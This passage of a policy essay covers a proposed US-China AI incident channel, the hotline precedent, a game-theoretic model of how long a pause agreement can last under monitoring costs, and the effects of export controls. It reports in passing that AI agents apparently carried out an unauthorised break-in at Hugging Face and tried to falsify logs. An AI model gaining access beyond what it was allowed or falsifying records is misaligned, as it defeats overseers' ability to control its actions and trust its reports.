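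The two governments had agreed to little more than an intention to open the channel. InfoCom's *US and China Agree on a Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. *What the US and China Will Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue*, a Chinese state-media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, reports that a person involved on the Chinese side said time had been short. The commentary suggests that the governments next define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for notification and decide what happens to a government that fails to notify.

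In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be one trigger for use of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted. Triolo adds that the governments can't share incidents they don't know about, so both would first have to make their own companies report serious ones.

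On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

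It is unclear whether the officials' exchange due in November took place. United Daily News reported in *US-China AI Dialogue to Begin* that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in a Caixin essay, *US-China AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next*, that the exchange should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

### What earlier agreements achieved

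The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions had a narrower precedent in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to accept inspections or give up a programme it was known to want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Both agreements concern military decisions, so they would not prevent an accident in a bank or a biology laboratory.

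The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a better model for the incident channel. The two governments set up this teleprinter link in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to help it. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking this.

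An AI incident would be harder to explain to a rival. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government could show that AI agents inside the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. The government might not know whether they were. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. During that week, a government would have had no explanation to give over a hotline. VOA notes that the agents had also tried to falsify logs, so a government could unknowingly pass on false records.

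A channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. The American and Chinese militaries have long held talks on avoiding accidents at sea, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met again in November. But China cancelled those talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Governments might be less tempted to cancel an AI channel run by technical staff than a meeting of admirals, though either president could still close it.

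### Why growing computing power shortens an agreement

Reporting accidents does not slow anyone down. A more ambitious agreement would have both countries pause frontier AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the companion paper to Gan's model of competing laboratories, models how long such a pause could last.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries, and copying at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

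Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their AI's capabilities but continue safety research. Either could still secretly develop more capable AI while the other waits. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. Two years into the pause, the trailing country would need only 5.7 months to catch up, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same as on the first day.

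Gan gives each outcome a value for each country: 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 for a country whose secret advance succeeds. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country resumes development and both are back in a race. The agreement then has to meet two conditions:

1. Cheating must not pay. If inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time, it is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That is no better than keeping the agreement.
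2. The inspections must be worth their cost. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

Less time to discover an advance means that a 32% chance requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, the cost rises as follows:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
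|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the agreement is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing, so both would reject it. The agreement and racing are worth the same when the catch-up time is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The pause reaches that point at month 18.9.

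That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If a country needs two months to resume development after a discovery, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader moves the date to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

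A 32% chance of detection is only enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start, at a cost of 5.2 each, which is far more than either gains from the agreement. A parliament would probably find the 68% hard to accept, even if a calculating rival would choose not to cheat.

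The values are also invented, as Gan makes clear, and the dates change a lot with them. With the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume development, so its threat to resume is not credible.

The model also includes the cost of inspections, but not the information they reveal. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns where an attacker should strike. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Inspectors could count chips, but a country that found a more efficient way to train models could do more with the same number.

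### What a larger lead buys

In the race models, a front-runner with a bigger lead can take more precautions, but nothing makes a real government or company do so. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and 29% if the leader stops alone for 12 months and puts the effort into safety research. If export controls also slow the follower's own research by a quarter, it needs 13.5 months to catch up. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the controls lower the risk by just one percentage point, to 28%. If it uses the additional six weeks for safety as well, the risk falls to 24%.

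OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and the administration wanted the lead in order to win, not to make time for pauses. The case for a larger lead therefore depends on a commitment to slow down once the lead is big enough, but nobody has made one.

An agreement is better than a lead mainly because it allows a longer pause. A 12-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 27%, barely lower than when the leader pauses alone. But the leader cannot safely pause alone for much longer than 12 months, while both countries can pause for 24 months if the agreement holds.

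| | Risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Risk if the other country continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The right-hand column shows a serious problem for both remedies. The low figures assume that the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe, for instance with a defence. If it can't, a careful leader mostly delays the accident until its less careful rival finishes. Sharing safety knowledge helps more in this case. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause falls from 94% to 47%.

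Supporters of a larger lead can also cite Gan's model, in which one country's caution can raise the total risk if that country ignores the other. If the leader limits its own monthly risk while the follower races, the risk from the leader's AI falls, but the total risk rises from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most at the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up.

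### How export controls could change the follower's behaviour

In Gan's model, the follower develops AI the same way whatever the leader does. But a real government might respond to export controls by taking more risks, as a hostile laggard with some chance of winning does in Stafford and colleagues' model. Controls could leave China too far behind to try to win, or they could make it more hostile and leave it close enough to take those risks. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

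Export controls could also give Chinese companies a reason to hide accidents. If a company had trained a model on smuggled chips, a full accident report would reveal where it got them, so the company might report a minor fault or nothing at all. There is no known case of this, but it is realistic, since investigators were looking into alleged chip smuggling in 2026.

The best reply is that a country with less computing power can build and run fewer dangerous systems. A laboratory with only enough computing power to run 100 agents would probably have caused a smaller incident than the one at Hugging Face. If controls halved the number of risky systems in China, accidents would become more common only if each remaining system became more than twice as likely to fail. This is a good argument as long as the shortage lasts. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while Trump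 said in November that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

But the reply works much better for frontier models than for the accidents people most often fear in finance and biology. A bank can give an existing agent access to too many accounts without any new chips, and a fairly small model can design proteins or viruses. A pause in frontier training would not stop either.

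A larger lead can also make an agreement easier to reach, because it gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats. In The Straits Times, Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold talks. But a larger lead can also make an agreement harder to reach, because the further behind a country is, the less it gains from freezing the race. In Gan's example, if the leader could expect 55% of the power from a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. An agreement between nearly equal countries is also risky, because each would have very little time to respond if the other advanced in secret.

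### Measures that help in either case

Some precautions make sense whether rivalry or neglect is the bigger danger. They don't require a government to slow down, and most help even if the rival is careless.

Notification between governments is most urgent when failures spread fast. If an update made a widely used model misread payment instructions, a warning from the first country to notice could let banks elsewhere switch the model off before their working day began. In biology, a government could report that a worker in an automated laboratory had caught an engineered virus. If cases doubled every four days, a warning two weeks earlier would let other countries act when there were about an eleventh as many cases.

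A government may still stay silent about an incident because a report could embarrass it and give the rival an argument for new sanctions. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report will not by itself lead to penalties. They could also start by reporting only incidents that have already crossed a border, which are hard to hide.

Shared test methods would help customers who can choose between American and Chinese models. For finance, the United States and China could agree on a simulated payment system and measure how often an AI agent exceeds its spending limit. For biology, they could measure how many disguised toxin genes each country's DNA-screening software misses, and exchange the method and the scores without publishing the genes.

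Governments will be more reluctant to share tests of hacking or weapons skills, since a rival could also use a good test to learn what to aim for. Tests of ordinary reliability reveal less and are more relevant to accidents, but they need regular changes because developers can train a model to pass a test they know.

A country can make itself more resilient to accidents without an agreement with its rival. A bank can practise making its most important payments for a day without its main AI supplier. A health service can look for unusual viruses in waste water and keep spare capacity for making vaccines. These preparations also help against deliberate attacks, and a rival has little reason to feel threatened by them. They protect better against accidents in finance than in biology. A well-prepared bank may restore its systems within days, but even the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public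 about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.
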